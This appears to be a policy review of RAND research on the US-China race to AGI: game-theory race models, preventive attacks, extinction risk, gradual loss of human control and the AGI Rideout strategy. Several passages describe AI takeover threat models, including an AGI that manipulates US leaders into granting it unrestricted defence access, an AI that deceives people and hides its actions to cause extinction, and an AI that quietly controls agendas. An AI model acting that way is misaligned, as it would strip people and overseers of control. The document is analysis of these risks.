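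Threats can help sustain restraint when the game is repeated. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. A country that cheats therefore gets a head start of only one round. If the ordinary returns are the same whatever the countries do, a country in the example gains from cheating only when c is below 1.2, compared with 12 in the single game. Restraint would then be stable with c at 5, a value that makes the single game a prisoner's dilemma.

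The threat works only if somebody notices the cheating. A side that cheated undetected for five rounds would expect to gain about 4.9 before damage, just below the damage of 5. After six undetected rounds the expected gain would be about 5.6, and cheating would be worthwhile. Inspectors could take some time to catch a violation, but they would have to work quickly compared with the pace of AI development.

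The threat also weakens as AGI approaches. A government that expected to reach AGI in the next round would not fear punishment in later ones, so the level of damage needed for restraint would return to 12. An agreement signed while AGI seemed ten years away could therefore collapse when a laboratory reported that it was close to AGI. Abraham and colleagues keep *p* constant throughout and suggest that later models let it change.

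### From mutual sabotage to cooperation

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games between the United States and China, starting with a single prisoner's dilemma. Economic growth is highest if the two countries cooperate, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. For illustration, suppose both economies grow by 4 per cent with cooperation and 2 per cent with mutual sabotage, while a lone saboteur grows by 5 per cent and its victim by 1 per cent. Sabotage then adds one percentage point to a country's growth whatever its rival does, but when both countries sabotage, each grows by two points less than if both had cooperated.

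Root then adds the wonder weapons that an AGI breakthrough might bring. These weapons make competition fiercer because a country that falls behind could lose much more than economic growth. In the earlier example, if the prize for being first were 1,000 instead of 100, the gain from accelerating alone would be 192, and it would take 16 times as much shared damage to make restraint stable.

Repeating the game also makes the rivalry worse in Root's models, though it can support cooperation in those of Abraham and colleagues. The two results are compatible because repetition helps when a country that has been cheated can punish the cheat later, and a wonder weapon could take away its power to do so. With such weapons in the game, more rounds may just give a rival more chances to win for good.

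The possibility of a preemptive strike adds to the instability. A government might be willing to wait if it were sure its rival would wait too, but waiting is dangerous if the rival might strike first. Each side's precautions can then look to the other like preparations for an attack.

Root's final extension adds existential and systemic risks from misuse, misalignment and proliferation, which build up over time. These risks could make it rational for the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation (stopping the spread of dangerous capabilities). Accumulation matters because a government may accept a danger for one year that it would not accept for ten. If racing in the first example also brought a 1 per cent chance each year of a catastrophe with a loss of 200 for each country, the expected loss would be 11.7 for a six-year race and 13.6 for a seven-year race. The best choice changes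 at 12, so a government that expected to win within three years would still accelerate.

Only risks that cooperation can still reduce should affect that decision. If criminals had already copied today's models, an agreement could not undo that, although it might keep the next generation out of their hands. Root's sequence is therefore a reason to act early, before much of the accumulated risk is beyond anyone's control. It doesn't show that the risks are large enough to outweigh wonder weapons and the fear of a first strike.

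### Incentives under the five problems

Incentives to cooperate may also differ from one danger to another. In August 2025 Michael Chase and William Marcellino published a RAND paper that sorts American and Chinese incentives for conflict, competition and cooperation under each of the five national security problems. They conclude, in passages quoted in RAND's *Reducing AI Risks* (2025), that at least some cooperation would probably help both countries avoid bad outcomes. But they do not expect it without "a deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomatic effort". They see an urgent need for dialogue, partly to keep competition from leading to an avoidable war.

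The model of Abraham and colleagues helps explain why it is useful to separate the problems. A wonder weapon would mainly increase the gap between A and B, because one country would gain at the other's expense. Shifts in national power would often do the same, though a country that adopted AI well might gain a lot without being first. Both problems encourage competition. Weapons made by non-experts and AI systems that nobody controls would mostly add to c, since a virus or a rogue agent could harm both countries, and instability would harm both too.

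The United States and China could therefore cooperate on some problems while competing on others. For example, they might warn each other about an escaped AI system without agreeing on who may build the most capable model. Even this limited cooperation would be risky, since a useful warning might reveal how one country monitors its networks or where its safeguards failed.

### Whether a faster race is safer

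Contributors to the 2025 collection from RAND and Perry World House disagree partly about the values in these models. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would still protect a country without AGI, which implies that A and B are closer together than many people assume. Brundage warns about cutting corners, which implies that c is high and rises with speed. He forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027, which leaves little time to introduce careful rules.

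Kreps's case for speed is that it would shorten the uncertain period before AGI. Abraham and colleagues leave this uncertainty out of their model, in which both countries know all the payoffs and probabilities.

The disagreement with Brundage depends on how much a faster race would raise the annual risk of a war or a catastrophic accident before AGI. If that risk were 3 per cent a year, for illustration, the total over ten years would be about 26 per cent. If a faster race cut the wait to four years without changing the annual risk, the total would fall to about 11 per cent, as Kreps would hope. But if it raised the annual risk above about 7.3 per cent, the total would exceed 26 per cent despite the shorter wait. The recommendation to move fast could therefore be wrong even if Kreps is right that a long wait is dangerous.

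The calculation also assumes that the danger ends when AGI arrives, which is doubtful. Brundage's concerns about misuse and poor security would apply at least as strongly to a finished AGI, and a country that had just fallen behind might be more frightened than before. But if AGI helped governments understand one another, as Kreps hopes, a shorter wait would bring that benefit sooner. The editors say the answer will probably depend partly on whether competitive pressure has the consequences Brundage expects.

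### Preventive attacks

A country could also try to win the race by attacking its rival's programme. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines whether AGI could lead states to start a war to secure its advantages or deny them to others. It sets out the factors that affect the risk of preventive war and considers three scenarios in which these factors could lead to one. It concludes that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

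This ordering is plausible. A country that attacks to prevent a monopoly cannot be sure that its rival will succeed or that AGI will be worth a war. A country that already has AGI knows more about what it would lose by sharing that power, and AGI may have strengthened its defences against retaliation.

The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to both parts of the conclusion. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly between 1945 and 1949. But Israel, widely believed to be the only nuclear-armed state in its region, bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Neither Iraq nor Syria could retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both could.

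In RAND's war scenario, Mushroom Cloud Computing, China considers drastic action because it is falling behind. If Burdette and Demelash's finding is right, officials should worry at least as much that the leading country, which could be the United States, will be tempted to use force to stay ahead.

The newsletter Import AI concluded from the research that if war becomes more likely when leaders believe in powerful AI, teaching them about its power could be dangerous, although keeping them ignorant hardly seems wise. RAND faces this problem because its AGI centre briefs officials and runs exercises about a possible Chinese lead. Briefings would reduce the danger if they explained the limits of a first-mover advantage as carefully as its possible benefits.

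*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) examines a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called mutually assured AI malfunction. Rivals would sabotage any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, and supporters hope this threat could prevent a race for dominance. The name deliberately recalls mutually assured destruction, in which the certainty of nuclear retaliation deters an attack.

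Mutual sabotage is the bad outcome of Root's opening game, but here the threat of it is supposed to keep the peace. A deterrent succeeds only if nobody has to carry it out. For that, both governments would have to know which actions would trigger sabotage, believe that it would work, and distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary AI research. A large training run is harder to interpret than a nuclear strike because it could have many purposes, so a government might sabotage a programme it had misunderstood.

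Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience has an advantage over the other two because a country needs no agreement to make its own networks and infrastructure harder to damage. In the model, greater resilience would make coming second less harmful. The Rideout strategy of Frelinger and Mueller also relies heavily on resilience.

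### Companies and unequal stakes

Abraham and colleagues assume that each country acts as one player and guides its companies' choices. In practice, American companies also race one another. The study mentions reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin pushed the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks to win the AGI race. The United States could accept a Chinese offer to slow down only if it could make Google and its competitors slow down too.

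More players also make trust harder to sustain. In the example with c at 20, a country should hold back if it is more than 60 per cent confident that every rival will do the same. If it has one rival, with a 90 per cent chance of holding back, that condition is easily met. If it has five, each with an independent 90 per cent chance, the probability that all of them hold back is 59 per cent, just below the threshold. The payoffs would also change in a real race with six players, but trust would still be harder to sustain.

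The two countries may also have different goals. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may be concentrating on the most advanced models while China may care more about spreading and adopting them. Suppose AGI is worth 70 to China if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, while the American values are still 100 and 40. China then gains only 2 by accelerating alone, and a shared risk of 5 would be enough to make it prefer mutual restraint. But the United States would still accelerate, and China would respond by doing the same, even though it would have preferred that both hold back.

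If coming second were better, perhaps because the follower could copy the leader's work and avoid its mistakes, B would be larger than A and neither country in the model would accelerate. Abraham and colleagues consider such an advantage plausible. Mueller's suggestion that China might let American companies go first fits this case, but officials would be unwise to rely on China doing so, since a follower can change its policy as soon as it believes that being first matters.

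### Beliefs and the finish line

Governments may also disagree about the danger. If American officials thought c was 20 and Chinese officials thought it was 5, China would accelerate whatever the United States did. American officials who understood this would have to accelerate as well, even if convinced that the race was a terrible idea. Avoiding the race therefore requires each government to recognise the risk and to believe that the other does too, which Abraham and colleagues call common knowledge.

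Sharing evidence about AI accidents could help create that knowledge. But a rival might suspect exaggeration, since a country that is behind has a reason to persuade the one ahead that AGI is too dangerous to build. Experiments that scientists in both countries could repeat would be more convincing than warnings from either government.

The models also require a point at which one country wins. The RAND and Perry World House editors did not give their contributors a common definition of AGI or of a race, and several contributors describe a competition for an AGI-enabled weapon without defining it. In the pentathlon that RAND describes, a country could win one event and lose another.

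Without a recognisable finish line, leaders would not know when the prize had been won or how far away it was. If progress were gradual, the returns from each round would matter more than A and B, and the race would look more like ordinary economic competition. That might make war less likely, but it could also make restraint harder to negotiate, because the countries would have no obvious point at which to stop.

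### Verification and the AI dialogue

Abraham and colleagues argue that countries can cooperate reliably only if they can check each other's commitments. Acceleration, as they define it, involves shifting resources away from reducing risk, and that would be especially difficult to check. Satellite images can show a new data centre, but not whether the laboratory using it has shortened its safety testing.

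The study cites nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as cases in which adversaries accepted restraint. The convention is a worrying precedent because it has no inspection system and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining it. Nuclear treaties are more encouraging, but inspectors could count missiles, and nobody yet has a comparable way to verify safe training practices.

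Vaynman and Volpe place AI in an arms-control "dead zone" because inspections would expose secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI systems recognisably different from civilian ones. Its members could require verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies might join because governments would pay more for compliant products, or for fear of losing access to valuable markets.

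The cartel would give companies commercial reasons to cooperate, which a treaty between governments might not. It could also reassure a government that a particular system was not a weapon. But it would do little to slow a race to AGI, because a general model can serve both civilian and military purposes. The members would have to prevent a state from secretly using a civilian-marked model for military planning.

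In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, just over a year after Chase and Marcellino had called for talks. How much the dialogue could achieve depends on which game the two countries are in. Promises of restraint would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, since each side would still do better by breaking them, but talks could matter a great deal in a coordination game. With c at 20 in the example, raising each government's confidence in the other from 50 to 70 per cent would change its best choice from acceleration to restraint.

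The agreement does not show which game the two countries are playing. A government gives up little by attending meetings, so it might attend whether it hoped to slow the race or intended to win it. A government that planned to accelerate would even benefit if its rival took the talks as a sign of restraint. Letting foreign experts examine a laboratory's safety testing, or promptly reporting an accident that nobody else had noticed, would be much better evidence of cooperation because either step would hurt a country that planned to cheat.

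Even if both countries continued to race, talks might still reduce the danger by setting up the back channel that players in Robot Insurgency wanted.

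## How RAND weighs loss of control against state competition

The shared damage in Abraham and colleagues' race model can come from a war or from an AI system that nobody controls, and the model uses the same mathematics for both. Officials sometimes have to choose which danger to reduce. An agreement that gives both countries more time for safety testing might shrink the United States' lead, and an analyst who spends a year studying Chinese laboratories cannot spend that year studying how to shut down a rogue AI agent. RAND's researchers approach this choice differently, mostly without estimating how likely either danger is.

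### Where each danger appears

In 2025 Michael Vermeer and two colleagues published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He explains the study in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* *The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026) considers what a national leader owes to citizens and to everyone else. The table compares these two papers with RAND's other main works.

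| Work | Misalignment or loss of control | Rivalry between states | Probability or rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitre, Senate testimony | One problem of five: artificial entities | Wonder weapons, systemic shifts and instability | Neither |
| Pavel and colleagues, eight futures | Central in The AGI Coup, but alignment matters in the others too | Central in most of the others | Neither: chosen for impact |
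| Day After AGI exercises | Central in Robot Insurgency | Central in Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise | Neither |
| Abraham and colleagues, race model | Part of the shared damage, c | The gap between A and B | Symbols, not estimates |
| Vermeer's extinction study | An AI that tries to kill everyone | Outside the question | No probability |
| Frelinger and Mueller, AGI Rideout | Not the main concern | The main concern | Avoiding disaster comes before winning the race |
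| Predd and colleagues, *Finding Common Ground* | People must keep meaningful agency alongside AI | Rivals must be stable enough to allow this | No rank: each depends on the other |
| Cibralic | Falls under catastrophic and irreversible risk | Falls under a leader's duty to citizens | Catastrophic risk limits the permissible strategies |

The two orders of priority in the last column concern disaster in general. A nuclear war and an uncontrollable AI would both be disasters, so neither order shows which deserves more attention. Pavel and colleagues quote one probability, from a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could automate all human tasks by 2047. That figure is an estimate of when AGI might arrive, not of whether people could control it.

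### What a count of scenarios misses

Rivalry appears more often than loss of control, but the counts depend on how each paper divides up its subject. Rivalry accounts for three of Mitre's five problems, and AI takes power in only one of the eight futures described by Pavel and colleagues. Mitre could have merged wonder weapons and systemic shifts into one problem about military power, or split artificial entities into escape and sabotage, without changing his mind about any of the dangers. Pavel and colleagues had a table with eight cells to fill, and an AI takeover fitted naturally into only one column. They would probably have written about the same number of takeover stories whether they thought the chance of a takeover was 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

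Counting the futures also leaves out how likely and how bad each one is. If seven futures about rivalry had a combined probability of 20 per cent and an average loss of 10 units, they would add 2 units to the expected loss. One future about loss of control, with a probability of 2 per cent and a loss of 500 units, would add 10.

The assumptions behind the futures show how much each risk matters better than a count of the futures does, because a reader can remove an assumption and see which futures still make sense. If China gave up on AGI, Cold War 2 and Authoritarian Advantage would no longer make sense, but The New '90s could still happen. If nobody could control AGI, none of the favourable futures could happen. By this test, misalignment matters far more than its share of one future in eight suggests.

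Numerical payoffs would show more directly how much weight each danger gets, but Abraham and colleagues leave readers to fill in the numbers. Recommendations reveal an author's priorities when they require a trade-off. Almost anyone can support both safety research and American leadership, but someone who would hold back an American model for six months of testing, knowing that China might catch up, is more worried about loss of control than about state competition.

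The amount RAND spends on each danger would also indicate how it weighs them. However, the AGI centre's funding statement gives only the sources of its money, and RAND groups the centre's work under headings such as strategy and preparedness, which don't separate the two dangers. RAND's *Research and Commentary* lists 75 of the centre's publications and commentaries, but counting those by topic would give a short opinion piece the same weight as a long series of exercises. Even a full budget could mislead, since RAND has decades of experience in deterrence and may study state competition partly because it already has the expertise.

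### The extinction study

Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. He explains in Scientific American that they counted only the death of every human being as extinction, so the collapse of civilisation was not enough. They also asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try.

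Vermeer's team looked for physical and practical limits on what an AI could do with nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change, because they doubted that forecasts were much use to policymakers. Forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10 per cent, a range wide enough to support almost any policy. Vermeer describes the team's work as an analysis with no players, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* calls it wargaming.

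Total extinction is a very demanding standard. Vermeer thinks the species could eventually recover from a few thousand survivors, and a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive.

Nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone. Vermeer's team expected some people to survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs did, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

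The team regarded a pandemic as a plausible extinction threat because it judged that engineered pathogens could in principle kill nearly everyone. The AI's main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves once they understood the danger.

Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move to places that remained habitable, even the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. If an AI arranged their production on a huge scale and evaded international monitoring, it could make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people.

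Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard for an AI to achieve, "though not completely out of the realm of possibility". For two of the three threats, the team found a route to extinction that it could not rule out. The hypothesis holds only on a strict reading of the word "conclusively".

The team also identified four things that an AI would need, and concluded that it would fail without all of them:

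- an objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without people, since it would still have to find the last survivors after society collapsed

The four conditions are unlikely to be independent, so multiplying their probabilities could understate the chance of all four. A system that is good at deceiving people could use the same skill to gain control of factories, and one that controls factories could build the machines it needs to manage without people. If each condition had a 1 in 4 chance, the chance of all four would be 1 in 256 if they were independent, but with these links it might be much closer to that of the least likely condition, in this case 1 in 4.

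The conditions are more useful as signposts. The last one depends heavily on robots, so an official could track the spread of machines that maintain power stations and computer hardware without estimating the chance of extinction.

The requirement that the AI have extinction as its objective is more doubtful. An AI pursuing some other aim might decide that people were in the way and kill them as a means to that end. Vermeer's team could correctly reply that the AI would still have to adopt extinction as a goal at some point, and that none of its scenarios could happen by accident. But the developers might have no warning, since nobody would have given the system that goal.

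Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development as a precaution. He argues in Scientific American that a shutdown makes sense only if people don't care much about the benefits of AI. This is too strong, because someone who cares a great deal about those benefits might still accept a ten-year delay if it made them much safer to obtain. Whether the delay would be worthwhile depends on how much it would reduce the risk, and the study gives no initial probability for that risk.

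### Losing control gradually

Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, thinks people could lose their agency, the capacity to set and pursue their own values, to AI without any dramatic moment. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), he describes modelling this process with the RAND mathematician Alvin Moon. The AI does not need a hostile objective for it to happen. The loss might even feel like a relief, because decisions would seem to be getting easier.

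Boudreaux and Moon use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to examine which coalitions can settle an outcome when a group includes AI systems. In a committee of five people that decides by majority, for instance, any three members can settle a vote. If AI systems replace two of the people, the remaining three can still outvote them. Replacing a third person transfers control to the AI systems, even though that replacement may have been as sensible as the first two. The three AI systems can then win any vote without human support, and the two remaining people need the support of at least one AI system to win.

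This example combines two of the model's mechanisms: people drop out of decisions, and AI systems become members of the group. In the third mechanism, agenda control, the AI has no vote and only selects the options that people see. Five people could vote freely on three proposals without learning that the AI had discarded seven others. Boudreaux considers this the subtlest mechanism because it is practically invisible.

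Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task an AI handles. The override rate is ambiguous, because a doctor who rarely overrides an AI may have stopped thinking, or the AI may nearly always be right. An auditor could tell the difference by planting a few wrong recommendations and seeing whether the doctor catches them. Boudreaux and his colleagues are developing "agency audits", which would assess how a new model affects human decision-making, much as existing tests assess how useful a model is for cyberattacks.

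People might be unable to reverse a loss of control, because the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from thousands of institutions would be slow and expensive. The second and third obstacles can arise even if the AI is aligned. For example, a company that dismissed its experienced accountants ten years ago would struggle to replace even a perfectly obedient system.

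### Finding common ground

Boudreaux and four others also wrote *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, which centers on human agency. Fudan University in Shanghai, which published a Chinese version of the paper, describes a debate between one camp that insists on rapid progress and another that sees AI as an existential threat. The camps talk past each other because each treats the danger it fears as the whole problem. The first camp tends to fear domination by a rival that gets AGI first, while the second fears domination by AI itself.

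In Fudan's summary, Predd and colleagues build their strategy around agency and optionality, which means keeping choices open. This gives the two camps something in common, because a country loses the ability to choose its own future if a rival can dictate to it or if it depends on machines it cannot overrule. The idea also goes beyond technical alignment, since an AI could be perfectly aligned with one government and leave everyone else with no choices.

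Predd and colleagues propose a global security architecture that keeps competing powers stable enough to build an "ecosystem" in which people live alongside AI and retain meaningful agency. Stability and human agency depend on each other, because a government that expects to be attacked soon will not wait for its generals to check an AI's advice, and an AI that nobody controls could wreck an agreement between governments.

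The United States and China have a reason to help build this architecture because, as Predd and colleagues put it, they share an interest in "avoiding futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed". According to a later essay from the centre, which RAND lists alongside its publications, governments had time to adapt to nuclear weapons but will not have it with AGI. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, 18 years after the first atomic bombs fell. If AGI developed much faster than that, governments would have to make equivalent arrangements before it arrived.

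This is a better starting point than asking either camp to admit it is wrong, but the shared interest may be limited. Each government wants to protect its own self-determination, and one way to do that is to dominate the other. The two governments might also mean different things by "agency", since the Chinese leadership could keep full control of its AI while ordinary citizens had very little say. The framework is useful only if it produces specific commitments that both sides could accept for their own reasons, such as keeping people in charge of nuclear launches.

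### Loss of control as a secondary problem

Katzke and Futerman's argument against a race to superintelligence can also be used to criticise research organised around US security, although they did not direct it at RAND. If the race makes loss of control more likely, an analyst who starts from American advantage has misunderstood the problem. Starting there makes safety one consideration in a competition, to be given up whenever the rival seems close. It also makes China look like the main threat even when American and Chinese officials face the same danger from their own AI systems.

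A scenario in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University, shows how this could happen. An American AGI persuades US leaders to give it unrestricted access to every defence system by insisting that only an AGI can stop China's AGI. It takes full control in May 2030. Within 12 hours the Chinese AGI judges the threat almost certain and responds, and the two systems destroy each other along with nearly all advanced technology. The Americans lose control because they fear losing to China, so a planner who treated rivalry and loss of control as separate problems would miss the connection.

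Some of RAND's work is open to this criticism. Mitre's testimony includes only a few sentences on misalignment and loss of control, and their only citation is to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's 2023 testimony to another Senate subcommittee. Jackson (2026), subtitled *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, presents resilience and risk management as "core elements" of a competitive national strategy. That may be the best way to persuade officials who care mainly about competition, but they may drop a precaution if they decide it makes the country less competitive.

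Other RAND authors reject the priority that critics say the frame sets. Frelinger and Mueller do not aim to win the race, and Mazarr opposes threatening to attack a rival's AI projects. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war. Participants in Two Moonshots were free to put safety first but disagreed about whether to do so.

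Cibralic gives the clearest answer, using the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between two kinds of reason. An agent-neutral reason applies to everyone. For example, suffering is bad, so anyone has a reason to reduce it. An agent-relative reason depends on who someone is. A U.S. president, for example, has particular duties to American citizens. Nagel thought that both kinds make legitimate demands and that reasoning cannot remove the tension between them. Cibralic argues that leaders should first let catastrophic and irreversible risk limit which strategies are permissible, then pursue national advantage only within that limit, rather than simply balance the two kinds of reason.

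The difference from ordinary balancing can change which policy a leader chooses. Suppose a fast AI programme is worth 100 units to Americans but carries a 5 per cent chance of irreversible catastrophe, while a slower one is worth 80 and carries a 1 per cent chance. If the catastrophe would do 300 units of harm, balancing favours the fast programme by 85 units to 77. A leader who refused to accept more than a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe would have to choose the slower one, however much the fast one benefited Americans.

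The rule is harder to apply when a rival is already racing. If China's programme alone created a 3 per cent risk, every American strategy might exceed the limit, and the leader would still need a way to choose among them. Applying the limit also requires at least a rough probability, which most of RAND's work avoids giving. Even so, Cibralic puts preventing loss of control ahead of beating China.

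In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory argues that Vermeer's team overlooked the possibility that an AI could take control first and cause extinction later. Those who seize power, it points out, seldom need to kill everyone first. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of the population. An AI might need even less force if it could manipulate the media or pay people to work for it. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The Observatory also objects that a superintelligent system need not limit itself to the three threats that the team examined.

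The Dutch comparison is imperfect, because the Netherlands surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and other countries were able to liberate it five years later. But the second difference strengthens the Observatory's point, since no outside power could rescue humanity from an AI that controlled the whole world. A reader who commented on the article defended RAND by saying it had deliberately chosen a narrow question. This is a fair defence of the study, but less so of Vermeer's essay, which goes on to reject a shutdown. Any judgement about a shutdown has to consider takeovers and disasters that leave survivors, as well as extinction.

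The Observatory also accuses RAND of a "wait and see" approach. This is unfair to Vermeer's Scientific American essay, which calls for fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and investment in AI safety research. The Observatory found more cause for concern in the full study, noting that Vermeer's team treated two of the three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons as serious risks, and ruled them out as extinction threats only because a nuclear winter would leave survivors.

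### The charge of speculation

Many people would criticise RAND for the opposite reason. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* makes the general case, again without naming RAND, that more urgent harms from AI should come first. Fraud and discrimination already have identifiable victims, and a regulator can check whether a measure against them worked, which nobody can do for a catastrophe that has never happened.

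RAND's method adds to the problem, because researchers who choose scenarios for their impact and give no probabilities have little basis for rejecting a frightening story that is almost impossible. RAND's funding is another reason for suspicion. Donors to its AGI work include Open Philanthropy, which has long supported research on catastrophic AI risk. Even donors with no influence over the findings can affect which questions get funded.

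Interest in the subject comes from government as well as from such donors. RAND (2024) assessed global catastrophic risks under a task order for the Department of Homeland Security, and RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) lists AI as one of the six threats and hazards it covered. An official who wants to know whether AI receives too much attention has to compare it with other risks, which is difficult to do from work on AGI alone.

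Pavel and colleagues answer the charge by quoting the economist Thomas Schelling, who warned, in writing about Pearl Harbor, that planners tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. His warning is a good reason to examine unfamiliar possibilities, but it doesn't show that any particular one is likely. Participants in a roundtable described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) gave a more specific reason to plan early, which was that expert forecasts of the time until AGI varied widely but had shortened. They also agreed that US strategy has to take account of China, but warned against treating the competition as a simple race.

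The attack on Hugging Face makes part of the danger less speculative than it was when Mitre testified to the Senate, but it is not evidence that an AI could cause extinction. RAND's best defence on that subject is its extinction study, in which sceptical researchers tried to make a vague fear specific and largely ruled out one of the three routes to extinction.

Vermeer also offers a way to reduce the conflict over priorities, arguing in Scientific American that the development practices that reduce extinction risk would also reduce smaller, more certain harms. This argument works well for inexpensive measures such as better testing, which people worried about either fraud or extinction could support. It does not help with a long pause in development, which would be hard to justify by fraud alone.

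RAND's researchers disagree about which AI risk to fear most. RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024) introduces an event at which five experts each named the biggest risk from AI, and The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* reports that they were divided. Mueller thinks AI is unlikely to take over military forces and start wars in the near term. Vermeer finds pandemics and nuclear war more real and tangible than "AI doom", and thinks an AI could cause extinction only if it intended to. Boudreaux worries about a loss of control that nobody intends and people might not notice.

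These views lead to different kinds of monitoring. An official who found Vermeer more convincing would watch for AI systems that deceive people, control weapons or factories, and could keep running without human help. One who agreed with Boudreaux would start with hospitals, banks and government offices, and check how often people there still overrule AI systems.

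## What RAND recommends

RAND's fullest answer to the danger of an AGI race is the AGI Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published in April 2026. They worry that states will race all out because each expects the first to get AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and its leaders to have as many choices as possible afterwards. They do not propose trying to win the race or slow it.

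### The AGI Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller drew inspiration from the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Submarines that could survive a first strike, for instance, gave each superpower less reason to launch one. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI ecosystem, including its laboratories and data centres, harder to knock out. It would also learn to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly, before they tempted an adversary into aggression.

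The two parts would restrain different governments. In the earlier calculation, a government would lose 100 if its rival gained a decisive advantage and 20 if it attacked the rival's data centres. With an even chance of success, attacking was worthwhile once the government thought a decisive breakthrough more than 40 per cent likely. If the United States spread its computing over enough sites to halve the chance of success, Beijing would have to be more than 80 per cent sure of a breakthrough before it attacked. If counters halved what the United States would lose from a Chinese breakthrough, Washington would also have to be more than 80 per cent sure.

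The comparison with submarines is imperfect because a submarine deterred attacks by being able to fire back, and a data centre that survives only lets its owner carry on working. Resilience can take away the benefit of an attack, but the United States would need other means to punish the attacker.

An anonymous blog critique published two days after the paper, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), describes more of the plan. According to the critique, Frelinger and Mueller think supporters of a sprint to AGI rely on five assumptions at once: the United States will get there first, the benefits will come quickly, rivals will not attack in the meantime, the advantage will last, and society will cope with the disruption. If the assumptions were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be about 33 per cent.

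The critique also reports that Frelinger and Mueller want two new bodies, a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, which would work with the Pentagon's existing Strategic Capabilities Office. The intelligence centre would watch foreign AI programmes for new military threats so that the United States could prepare counters in time. The anonymous author doubts that new agencies would be fast, since they often add procurement delays and disputes over responsibility. Such delays would be a serious problem if a counter had to be ready within weeks.

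The same critic sees a contradiction in the plan for an intelligence centre. Mueller and his colleagues reject the threat of sabotage partly because nobody can reliably tell when a rival is about to reach AGI, yet Rideout depends on spotting dangerous applications of AI early. But Rideout can tolerate many more false alarms than a policy of sabotage can. If analysts wrongly report that China has a new kind of drone swarm, the United States wastes money on a defence against it, whereas an attack based on a false report that China is about to reach AGI could start a war. A weapon that the analysts miss entirely would still be a problem for Rideout.

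According to the critique, the paper describes Rideout as relatively cheap, but that depends on the comparison. American investment in advanced AI already runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If hardening and dispersal added 5 per cent to an annual bill of $400 billion, they would cost $20 billion a year, before any spending on counters or new agencies. That is far less than a major war would cost, but enough for companies to resist paying it themselves, especially if a competitor did not have to.

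Rideout also requires Beijing to see American precautions as defensive. A country that moves its data centres underground might be protecting them, or it might be preparing to do something that would provoke an attack on them. Cold War planners faced the same problem with fallout shelters, which could look like preparation for starting a nuclear war. Frelinger and Mueller reject victory as the goal, which might help, but only if Chinese officials believed that the United States was not seeking it.

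### Rideout with and without a lasting advantage

How well Rideout would work depends on which country reaches AGI first and whether its lead lasts.

| | The follower catches up | The lead keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| **United States first** | Resilience protects American AI until the lead ends | Resilience matters most, because China has the strongest motive to attack |
| **China first** | Counters limit what China can do in the meantime | Counters fall further and further behind |

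If China reached AGI seven months before American companies did, it might use that time to find flaws in American military networks or design better tactics for an attack on Taiwan. Under Rideout, the United States would already have clean backups for its networks, teams ready to work on counters, and AI projects spread out enough to survive sabotage. American companies would then catch up without either country having fought a war over a temporary gap.

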